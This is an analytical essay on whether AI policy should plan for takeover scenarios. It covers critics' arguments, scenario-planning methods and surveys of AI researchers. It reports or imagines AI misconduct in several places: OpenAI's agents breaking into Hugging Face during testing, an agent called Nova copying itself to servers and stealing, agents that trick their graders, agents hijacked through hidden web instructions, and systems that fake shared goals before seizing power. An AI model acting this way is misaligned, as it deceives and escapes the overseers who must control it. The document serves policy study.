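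Other measures, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report accidents, would help on either view. People who reject takeover scenarios can also support strict rules on present uses of AI. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against current harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and job losses.

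### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

Five months after the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, accepted that the word "normal" had misled some readers. They had not meant that AI's effects would be mild or predictable. For instance, most observers had not foreseen how many people would form attachments to chatbots, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. They pointed out that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions had been "eerily accurate" about the technology, but that he had mostly got the direction of its social effects wrong, as he conceded. They concluded that governments should get better at adapting instead of relying on predictions.

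The guide also restated their main claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The Hugging Face attack challenges this claim because OpenAI was still testing the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving an agent computers and a route to the internet is already a form of deployment. But then rules for deployment would have to begin before public release, as the earlier example of a testing law also suggested.

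In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI was normal. He agreed that its effect on jobs had been slow so far but thought its dangers were different, partly because even its developers cannot foresee what new models will be able to do. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They wrote that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", so protection against misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They were optimistic about this in the long run, since security experts have for years used "superhuman" tools to find software flaws. However, they did not expect a smooth transition and said that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk.

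They wrote this about human attackers, but it applies equally to an AI that attacks on its own initiative, so their case against a sudden takeover must depend on how strong society's defences are.

In the May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also made their objection to restrictions more precise. They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Voluntary testing before release would score low on these criteria, while requiring a licence for every new model would score much higher. They accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help briefly, but think open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

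Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative, resilience, requires legislatures to pass laws, fund defences and get agencies to work together. Their most damaging admission is that the American government has a poor record at all of this. A supporter of restrictions could fairly reply that a few months' delay is worth more if hospitals are still undefended. Kapoor and Narayanan would say that the delay is only useful if somebody uses the time to defend them.

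### Film plots and decisive moments

Timothy B. Lee objects mainly to how takeover stories simplify events. In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (Understanding AI, August 2024), he compares them with *The Imitation Game*, a film in which the codebreaker Alan Turing has a brilliant idea in a bar, runs back to his machine and breaks the German code within minutes. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park and improved their methods over months. Lee thinks stories of AI doom likewise have too few characters and depend too much on one decisive moment, when a system starts improving itself.

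Lee argues that this moment will never come because the process has already begun. Meta's report on its Llama 3.1 models mentions more than 30 uses of earlier Llama systems to produce or filter training data. The report credits 736 people, compared with about 170 for Llama 2. AI was doing more of the work, but Meta also needed more people. Lee expects this to continue, and thinks Bostrom's idea of a leap to superintelligence within "minutes, hours, or days" makes no sense for systems this complex.

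His criticism fits Bostrom's 2014 book better than it fits *AI 2027*, where research speeds up through a series of systems over many months and Agent-4 consists of 300,000 copies. Progress can also be smooth and still too fast for a parliament to respond to. The Llama figures show that Meta needed many engineers in 2024, which is weak evidence about what a much more capable system would need.

Lee also doubts that a single superintelligence would rule the world. The Mint column partly supports him, arguing that the lead in AI keeps passing from one company to another and that a company that built a self-improving model might stay ahead for only a month or two. But competition among AI systems would protect people only if some of the systems remained on people's side. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in the Hugging Face attack, but they all came from one company, so the attack is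 little evidence of whether rival companies' systems would cooperate.

### Accepting the risk but rejecting the story

Marcus also has an objection that would apply even if AI progressed quickly. He calls *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and thinks it persuades readers mostly through narrative techniques. For example, it introduces Agent-3 in a scene where the president's advisers discuss it, so the authors don't have to explain how anyone built it. Adding detail to a story often makes it more convincing, even though it can only make the story less probable. Marcus points to experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people judged a detailed description more likely than a vaguer one that included it.

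Marcus illustrates this with a calculation. If the darker ending requires eight independent developments, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion. He calls 5 percent generous but doesn't derive it from anything, and the result depends heavily on it. At 50 percent each, the chance would be about 0.4 percent, and at 80 percent, about 17 percent. The developments are also not independent, since a method that made AI agents reliable would make several later steps easier. Above all, the calculation covers only one ending, in which human-like pets replace humanity, and AI systems could take over in other ways.

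Even so, Marcus wants regulation. He complains that the United States has passed almost no laws on AI risks and says that if *AI 2027* helps to change that, "it would be great". He fears it will do the opposite, because companies can use the idea that AGI is imminent to raise money, and a story about a race with China encourages officials in both countries to race. He would prefer international research on safer kinds of AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. *AI 2040* includes an agreement between the United States and China, which partly addresses his complaint that the earlier story never considered cooperation.

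The Breakthrough Journal essay comes from two writers who have spent much of their careers criticising predictions of environmental catastrophe. They claim no expertise in AI, but they think it can do terrible damage without any will of its own, and they want governments to examine the actual pathways to disaster. They criticise a 2025 RAND study of human extinction on these grounds. They say RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but thought an AI system might secretly make enough powerful greenhouse gases to cause it. The writers ask why such a system could not make more warheads instead. They add that a war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be unthinkable even if humanity survived it.

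They also call the idea of misalignment incoherent, because people apply it both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor largely avoid this problem by defining misuse as a person with bad intentions getting what they asked for, and misalignment as a system acting against the intentions of its developer or user. The writers make a stronger point when they say that the well-known incidents happened in tests that pushed models to their limits, as test pilots do with aircraft. But a test flight is supposed to endanger only the people who agreed to it, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

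Benthall (2026) asks for similar precision in a blog post, *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. He uses a standard formula, risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, and objects that "AI" is far too vague to be a hazard. For an attack on a power grid, the hazard might be a hacker with an AI tool, the exposure the homes and hospitals that need electricity, and the vulnerability how easily the grid fails. An official could then reduce the vulnerability without knowing exactly how likely the attack was. The formula is harder to apply to a takeover if, as in MIRI's comparison with chess, the opponent can switch to whichever weakness remains. But that comparison does not help an official decide what to protect first.

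### The industry's interest in the story

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, 7 October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the idea of extinction on everyone else. In his view, companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are too advanced for outsiders to understand, and journalists have accepted it. He therefore thinks critics should challenge the framing instead of arguing about whether the risk is 10 percent. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), O'Sullivan similarly argues that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

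Companies have an interest in how people see their products, and officials should remember this when a company proposes rules for its own industry. It is less clear that the industry invented the takeover story. Good and Vinge published their warnings decades before today's AI companies existed, and MIRI wants to ban what those companies are trying to build. MIRI also agrees with O'Sullivan that superintelligence is not inevitable, since a ban would otherwise be pointless.

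The evidence about companies' motives is mixed too. Business Standard's *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026) expressed suspicion that company heads' calls for restraint were "performative virtue signalling", but noted that OpenAI's chief executive had suggested delaying the company's stock market listing over safety concerns. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said the fear was "not a marketing stunt". In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said executives sound calmer in public than in private.

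Arguments about motive can also be made against the sceptics. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Doubts about either side's motives don't settle whether a takeover is possible. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that the company heads may be serving themselves, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

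### Whether takeover talk crowds out present harms

Sinha (2026) complains in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety concerns "completely hijacked" public and policy discussion of AI in September 2026, as they have about once a year since the open letter of 2023. The Breakthrough Journal writers also think that fear of misaligned machines has diverted attention from the ways people might misuse AI. If they are right, takeover scenarios do harm even when nobody acts on them, because officials neglect problems such as biased hiring software.

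Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how concerned they were about various dangers. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about present problems, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, than about extinction, whichever headlines they had seen.

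The size of the sample makes a large distraction effect on ordinary readers unlikely. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* adds that Hoes called the extinction story "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, so she was hardly biased in its favour. Hoes put her conclusion more cautiously in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

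However, the experiments measured what people worry about after reading a few headlines, which is very different from months of news coverage and lobbying. People can also worry about two things at once, while legislators have to divide a limited amount of time. If a committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends four on superintelligence, it has six left for everything else, however strongly its members feel about biased software. But alarm about takeover might persuade the committee to hold fifteen days of hearings instead of ten. To find out which happens, researchers would have to compare hearings, staff and spending before and after a surge of concern such as the one in September.

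Narayanan and Kapoor report that American state legislatures considered 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens. Talk of extinction had not stopped lawmaking, though the total does not show which bills would have passed without it. Some laws also address both present harms and takeover risks. A law that protects whistleblowers, for example, would cover an employee who reports a biased hiring tool as well as one who reports that an AI agent has escaped from a test.

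## The case for planning for takeover as one possibility among several

Some people would plan for a takeover as one possibility among several. They look for measures, such as protection for whistleblowers, that appeal both to those who expect a sudden takeover and to those who think it far-fetched, so that officials don't have to decide first who is right. Governments have to buy hospital software and write rules for data centres now, while the experts still disagree. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about how soon AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and that this disagreement may last until events settle it.

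A government that stakes everything on an AI takeover by 2030 will have given up useful technology for nothing if progress stalls. One that counts on slow change will be unprepared if progress speeds up. *AI Preparedness*, a list of twenty policy options from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, calls relying on a single forecast a strategic trap. A government can avoid the worst of both outcomes by choosing measures that do reasonably well in several futures. It can include takeover among those futures without thinking it likely, as long as it considers takeover possible and serious enough to check.

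### How scenario planning works

Planners start by picking the few uncertainties that would most affect a decision. A health ministry considering a ten-year contract with one supplier of AI systems might pick how fast AI improves and how many companies will be able to supply it.

It then combines the possible answers into four futures, in which AI improves quickly or slowly and there are many suppliers or few. The ministry writes a short account of each and considers how the contract would work in it. If AI improves fast, hospitals will spend most of the decade with an outdated system. If only one supplier survives, it can charge what it likes at renewal. The contract works well only if improvement is slow and suppliers are plentiful. A three-year contract that lets hospitals take their data elsewhere costs more per year but is tolerable in all four futures, so the ministry chooses that version.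 Finally, the ministry lists signs that would show which future is arriving. For instance, if the number of bidders fell from six to two, it might start developing its own system.

The British government already plans for several AI futures. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the Government Office for Science, combines six uncertainties into five scenarios so that departments can test policies against them. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* describes one in which AI systems have hidden goals, resist control and have gained significant power over critical systems. Officials can therefore test a policy against something close to a takeover without predicting one.

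### RAND's advice on forecasts

Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend in their April 2026 review that planners use AGI forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for, rather than build a plan around a single predicted year. They rate growth in computing power, investment and the general shift towards earlier dates as robust signals, but specific dates as weak ones, because nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. A planner could reasonably conclude that short timelines have become more plausible without accepting 2030 or any other year.

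Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts to show what a policy would change. If a minister hears only that a serious event has a 20 percent chance, she cannot tell whether any measure would lower it. She would learn more from two forecasts, perhaps 20 percent under present rules and 12 percent if companies had to report near misses.

Different policies also need different kinds of evidence. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it, so security rules should respond to what systems can do in tests. Governments can base help for displaced workers on measured job losses, provided that they have set up the programs to deliver it beforehand.

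RAND's 2024 wargames show why planners should write down their assumptions. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that players who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the American government to bypass its usual processes. If the players had also tried that response in a scenario where being first mattered little, they could have seen how much it depended on their assumption.

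For the last step of the method, Sarma and colleagues suggest signs that should make officials reconsider any plan that assumes a long wait, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or doing more than half of AI research. But they warn against tying a fixed response to such signs. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people dispute what they mean once a system crosses them. Their caution is realistic, but it weakens the method, because officials can hold a review at every sign and still do nothing.

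Three language models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, drafted most of the review. RAND's staff found some invented citations in the drafts and say they checked every reference. The review summarizes other people's research, so readers can check its main claims elsewhere. Its advice is harder to check, and the staff acknowledge that the three models might share blind spots.

### Five futures for AI

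The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers a more detailed set of futures, each with two endings. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) plot these futures by the speed of AI progress and by how far a single actor dominates the development of the most advanced systems. They admit that these two axes are not precisely defined and that each future's position is approximate.

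In Plateau, companies run out of good training data, AI agents learn to trick the programs that grade them, and investment largely stops. AI may then become a cheap everyday tool. Alternatively, a late breakthrough produces a powerful model that anyone can download, someone removes its safeguards, and hackers use it to attack shops and local governments.

In Big AI, five American companies sell agents that can do hours of office work but still need supervision. Either a European rival keeps up, or the companies fight Europe's regulations by threatening to leave.

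Diplomacy begins with rapid progress and then an accident. A user tells an agent called Nova to make quick profits, and it copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mostly through scams and theft, before its developer shuts it down. Governments start to cooperate and end up with either an international licensing system or a pause that gradually weakens because of rivalry between the United States and China.

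In Arms race, the same two countries run secret state projects, which lead to either a war over Taiwan or an uneasy balance among three blocs.

In Take-off, AI systems take over their own development, and by 2030 they run whole organisations while people approve their recommendations. One ending is prosperous, although people no longer feel in control. In the other, the systems turn out to have only pretended to share human goals. In early 2032 drones assassinate dozens of leaders, and the systems then build a successor that rules the world. By 2196 only 220 million people are left, living in protected zones.

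Only one of the ten endings is an outright takeover by force. The endings are examples with no probabilities attached, so this does not mean that such a takeover has a 10 percent chance.

### Scenario scrutiny

A planner can also use a story to test a single proposal in more depth. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone who proposes a policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether each government and company is doing what serves it best, given what the others are doing. If a treaty in the story survives only because nobody tries to cheat, the writer has found a weakness in the proposal.

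Retraining programmes are one example. Governments have often helped workers whose jobs disappeared move into new ones, but in a story where AI can do all office work, the writer has to name the new jobs and explain why AI could not soon do those too. Another example is a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to choose between using a system it distrusts and losing its lead to a Chinese rival, and the prospect of a lawsuit would hardly affect that choice. A supporter could reply that liability is meant for more ordinary harms. The AI Futures Project accepts this, but asks the supporter to find a story in which the law does matter and to consider how far that story departs from what is likely to happen.

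The team found a flaw in its own work this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could outperform the best programmers, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not yet exist, so it added an earlier crash programme to develop it.

Passing the test is not enough. The AI Futures Project compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client should require one, but it does not earn the builder the contract. Writers may also be too easy on themselves. Friedman objected that even *AI 2040*, the team's own attempt, assumes the political change it needs. A reader commented on the original post that leaders sometimes act out of pride or on a whim, so a story in which everyone follows their interests may mislead. The project allows for such behaviour but thinks the writer should give a reason for it.

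### Two policies in five futures

Suppose a government is considering two measures. One would require companies to tell a public office whenever an AI system causes serious harm or evades control, including during internal testing. The other, starting in early 2027, would halt all training runs larger than the largest so far, jointly with as many other countries as will agree. The entries in the table are illustrations based on events in the five stories, not findings of the Centre for Future Generations.

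| Future | Duty to report AI incidents (illustration) | Halt on the largest training runs (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Shows officials early how hackers use free models | Blocks one giant run, which would either have disappointed or have led to the wave of hacking |
| Big AI | Reveals attacks that hijack agents through instructions hidden on websites | Delays useful agents but leaves the five companies' hold on customers intact |
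| Diplomacy | Tells officials about a model's near-escape in 2026, before the Nova breach | Gains public support after the breach, but governments cannot rule out secret sites |
| Arms race | Misses the secret state projects, which would probably be exempt | Never starts or soon collapses, because neither side can check on the other |
| Take-off | Gives some warning until AI systems learn to hide what they do | Slows self-improvement if it starts in time, but less so once better methods matter more than bigger runs |

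The reporting duty does some good in four of the futures and little harm in any. The halt could be extremely valuable in Take-off but is costly or unworkable in most of the others. A government that chose only policies that performed acceptably across all the futures would adopt the reporting duty and drop the halt.

Supporters of a halt would object that in the worst future, officials might learn of a disaster through the reporting duty but be unable to stop it. Judging policies by how many futures they help in favours mild measures, which seldom do harm, even if only a drastic one could prevent the worst outcome. A planner therefore also has to consider how bad each future is and whether people could recover from it.

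The exercise is more useful for finding out why a policy fails. In both Diplomacy and Arms race, the halt fails because neither the United States nor China can verify what the other is doing. The AI Futures Project found the same gap in its own draft. A government can work on verification without wanting a halt today. The American think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, as one of several steps that would create "option value". Preparing now would give the government the ability to choose a halt later.

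Take-off also shows how to improve the reporting duty. In this scenario, as in *AI 2027*, the leading company uses its best model for its own research, so the duty has to cover internal use as well as testing. Staff who raise concerns get poor reviews or wait longer for security clearance. A duty that relied on managers to report could therefore miss the most important incidents, so the government would also have to protect whistleblowers. Officials who had considered only Plateau and Big AI might not have seen the need for these changes.

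### Who chooses the futures

The results depend on which futures planners include. Six uncertainties with just two possible answers each would give 64 combinations, and GO-Science published five futures. Many of the 64 would make no sense, but planners still have to choose among the rest. The Centre for Future Generations gave priority to the scenarios it thought most relevant to policymaking. That is sensible, but it is a judgement about policy as well as AI. The Centre also thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for their input, so the resemblance between Take-off and *AI 2027* is not independent evidence for either.

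None of the five futures combines steadily improving AI with decades of slow adoption, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor consider most likely. Adding such a future could change the results. For example, a halt might do less harm there than in Big AI, because hospitals and firms would still be learning to use older models. Sarma and colleagues describe a position of this kind, but they do not develop another future they consider possible, a long stagnation in AI research. The UK government's *Futures Toolkit* advises planners to involve as diverse a group as they can, including people the policy would affect. A more diverse group is more likely to notice a missing future, though it would still have to leave out most possible futures.

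Readers may not give balanced attention to a balanced set of scenarios. Readers of the five futures will probably remember the drones that kill world leaders better than the scheduling assistants that no longer double-book meetings. The AI Futures Project says that relying too much on one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of writing one. It cites the simulation heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event more likely if they can easily imagine it. It recommends writing many scenarios with different starting points. That helps less if one team writes them all, and both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* lead to superintelligence.

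### If there is too little time

Scenario planning assumes that officials can watch for signs and then adjust. Sarma and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, as some heads of AI companies expect, because much of the preparation they recommend could come too late. In Take-off, AI doubles the pace of work on algorithms by mid-2026 and carries out nearly all research at the two leading companies by the summer of 2028. A government that noticed the first change and took two years to pass a law and staff an agency would be ready at about the time AI took over nearly all of that research.

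Sarma and colleagues treat this as a reason to start at once with whatever governments can do quickly, and to monitor AI far more often than once a year. People who would base policy on a takeover scenario can fairly answer that if the shortest timelines are also the most dangerous, officials should not divide their time evenly among five futures. As a compromise, a legislature could pass emergency powers now that take effect only if a specified warning sign appears. These powers would work faster than a review, but they would need a precise threshold, which Sarma and colleagues doubt anyone can set in advance.

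## What surveys and interviews of AI researchers have found

Several organisations have asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause a disaster, how quickly it might improve itself, and whether its development should slow down. None of the surveys and interviews described here included a question about whether governments should base policy on takeover scenarios, so they don't measure support for that. They do show what researchers think about some of the premises behind those scenarios, and a few questions about the pace and regulation of AI are closely related to the policy question.

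AI Impacts has asked researchers much the same questions four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which 2,778 people answered. AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on long interviews with 25 researchers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers a panel run by groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers an online poll by the news site Cybernews.

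| Study | Fieldwork | Who answered | Number | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2023, general question | October 2023 | Authors of papers at six leading AI venues | 1,321 | Chance that advances in AI cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts 2023, loss-of-control question | October 2023 | Same survey | 661 | Chance of the same outcome because people cannot control advanced AI | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
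| AI Impacts 2023, 100-year question | October 2023 | Same survey | 655 | Chance that advances in AI cause the same outcome within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| AI Impacts 2023, intelligence explosion | October 2023 | Same survey | 299 | Chance that an argument for much faster progress within five years is broadly correct | Median answer 41–60% |
| AI Impacts 2024 | December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 1,489 for three wordings together | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | General question: median 10%, mean 18.3% |
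| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | Researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere | 25 | Interviews on AI that automates AI research | 20 named it among the most severe and urgent risks |
| MIT panel | Late 2025 | Experts from 37 countries, including policy advisers | 272 | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from each of 24 risks | Above 10% for 18 of them |
| Cybernews poll | 1–9 October 2026 | Authors of AI papers, including preprints | 103 | How plausible it is that self-improving AI poses a major risk to humanity within five years | Very: 30.4%; somewhat: 33.3%; not at all: 7.8% |

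The percentages in the table measure different things. The 5 percent for the general question is the median probability that respondents gave. The 30.4 percent in the Cybernews poll is a share of respondents, who only had to say how plausible they found something.

### Why the median and the mean are so far apart

In 2023 the median answer to the general question was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent. A few high answers can create such a gap. If five people answered 1, 2, 5, 12 and 60 percent, the median would be 5 percent and the mean 16 percent. If the highest answer were 10 percent instead of 60, the mean would fall to 6 percent and the median would still be 5 percent.

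The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks. The mean also reflects how worried the most worried people are, which is useful if they have good reasons, but a few careless answers of 90 percent can raise it. Both figures are accurate, so advocates can quote the mean to alarm an audience or the median to reassure it.

Neither figure shows how widely researchers disagree. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that in December 2024 a quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more. He infers that the field cannot agree on anything, which leaves non-experts without a consensus to trust. Researchers agree on slightly more than he allows, since about three quarters of them gave at least 1 percent, a risk few people would call negligible.

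### The 10 percent figure

In a November 2026 television interview, Aaron Scher of MIRI cited AI Impacts and described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if people keep building it (TVW, *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). That figure matches the December 2024 survey. Portfolio and a Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, both give a median of 10 percent.

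However, Scher described the outcome too narrowly. AI Impacts asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A respondent who expected people to survive under the permanent rule of machines would have counted that outcome in their estimate, so the survey does not show how likely researchers think it is that everyone will die.

Scher also added a condition, "if we keep building it", that was not in the question. Respondents had to account for what they expected governments to do. A reader commenting on Hanania's article points out that some optimists presumably expect governments to ban or restrict the technology in time. A researcher might think that unregulated AI has a 30 percent chance of ending in disaster, expect strict laws, and answer 5 percent. It would be a mistake to quote that answer as an argument against strict laws, because it assumes they will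 be passed.

Opinion changed less between 2023 and 2024 than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. In 2023, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. In 2024, the figure for all three wordings combined was 51 percent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when less than a tenth of respondents switch from the lower answer to the higher one.

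The 2024 answers are also older than their publication date suggests. AI Impacts collected them four months before *AI 2027* appeared and a year and a half before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so they cannot show how either event affected researchers.

Expected dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) have moved more clearly. Respondents gave an even chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2047 in 2023, and by 2042 in late 2024. The median respondent in an earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), had already given an even chance of HLMI by 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. But that survey used the older and easier definition, under which machines only have to match a typical person in most professions, so AI Impacts' respondents now give a similar date for a much harder milestone.

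### How wording changes the answers

The 2023 survey shows how much wording matters. The median probability was 10 percent for the loss-of-control question and 5 percent for the general question about extinction caused by advances in AI. The probability for the general question should be at least as high, because it covers extinction through loss of control as well as other disasters, such as a war fought with weapons that AI designed.

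Each respondent saw only one of these questions, so nobody gave contradictory answers. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and the same gap had appeared in 2022, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The phrase about losing control probably made disaster easier to imagine by suggesting how it might happen. Marcus criticized the details in *AI 2027* for a similar reason. Grace and colleagues call the answers to the extinction questions mostly consistent, which is fair if a reader only wants to know whether researchers think the risk is closer to 5 percent or 0.005 percent.

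The format of a question matters too. AI Impacts also asked people to assume that HLMI would exist and to divide 100 percent among possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, was 9 percent, below the 16.2 percent for the general question, even though assuming that HLMI exists should, if anything, raise the estimate. Respondents may have given lower numbers because this format made them set aside some of the 100 percent for good outcomes.

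Questions about dates show even larger effects. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, such as 50 percent, and asked the other half how probable HLMI would be by a given year. Both formats measure the same belief, but respondents who named a year put the 50 percent point 17 years away, while the answers about probability implied 34 years. AI Impacts gives the two formats equal weight because it does not know which is more accurate.

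Respondents also expected machines to be able to do every task decades before they could do every occupation. In the 2024 survey, the dates for a 50% chance were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ, but suggest that people may think more about physical work when they consider occupations, or may imagine firms adopting the machines, although the question told them not to.

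In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, wording mattered even more. College graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. People who first saw the odds of some rare events gave much lower estimates. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn an estimate of 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million. Grace and colleagues think expertise and training in mathematics may protect AI researchers from such swings, but they accept that even average answers are not an accurate guide when small changes in wording alter them so much.

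### Whether researchers expect an intelligence explosion

Answers to the extinction questions are weak evidence about sudden takeover, because a disaster within 100 years could develop very slowly. AI Impacts' questions about an intelligence explosion are more relevant. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 299 researchers how likely it was that a particular argument for such an explosion was broadly correct. According to the argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. In less than five years, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast.

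The median answer was 41 to 60 percent, or about an even chance, as it had been in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that 54 percent of respondents that year gave the argument more than a 40 percent chance of being correct, compared with 51 percent in 2016. The other 46 percent in 2022 thought the argument was unlikely to be correct, giving it a chance of 40 percent or less.

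Someone could agree with the argument without expecting a takeover. The argument is about what could happen once AI does nearly all research, and it does not address who would control the results. A respondent might, for example, expect progress in medicine and materials to become ten times faster while companies remained firmly in charge.

Respondents answered more specific questions more cautiously. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80 percent chance that it would within thirty years. The median chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions was 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty. The typical respondent therefore seems to think a change as fast as the roughly one-year takeoff in *AI 2027* is unlikely but well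 worth considering.

These answers are not directly comparable with *AI 2027* because HLMI covers physical work as well as desk work, whereas the intelligence explosion in that scenario starts with software that automates AI research. If events followed the scenario, most of the acceleration might come before HLMI, and a question about the two years afterwards would miss it.

These medians hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, even though the expected date of HLMI became 14 years earlier. Researchers evidently grew more confident that powerful AI would come soon, but not that it would then improve explosively. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect a rapid acceleration but took the idea seriously.

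Takeover also requires AI systems that seek power. In a separate question, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. More than 80 percent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait the median respondent thought less likely than not. Many researchers therefore doubt MIRI's premise that capable systems would seek power.

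The Cybernews poll combined self-improvement, danger to humanity and a five-year deadline in one question. Nearly two thirds of respondents found such a risk at least somewhat plausible. But a person who puts the chance at 2 percent could still call it "somewhat plausible", and "major risk" might mean something much less severe than takeover. With only 103 respondents, the 30.4 percent figure would have a margin of error of about nine points even if Cybernews had chosen them at random.

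Respondents may also have understood self-improvement in different ways. In the same poll, 26.2 percent said that AI capable of improving itself with little human help already exists. That could be true if a system that writes much of its successor's code counts. Field and colleagues gave interviewees a stricter definition of an intelligence explosion, in which self-improvement eventually continues without people. More than half the Cybernews respondents also thought AGI would need a fundamental discovery, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6 percent thought the same of superintelligence.

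### Who answers

In 2023, AI Impacts reached 18,459 working email addresses and got a 15 percent response rate. In 2024, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or 10 percent, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. With response rates this low, the results can be misleading if people who fear AI are more likely to respond.

AI Impacts has several replies. Its invitations described the subject only vaguely, to keep people's views on risk from affecting whether they took part. It offered respondents $50 after a pilot showed that payment substantially raised the response rate, which should have attracted some people with little interest in the subject. It looked for signs that respondents differed from non-respondents and found none that would greatly change the results. A response rate of about 10 percent is normal for surveys sent to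 more than 20,000 people. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led critics to underrate the method, but accepts that its own brief account of the 2022 survey may be partly to blame.

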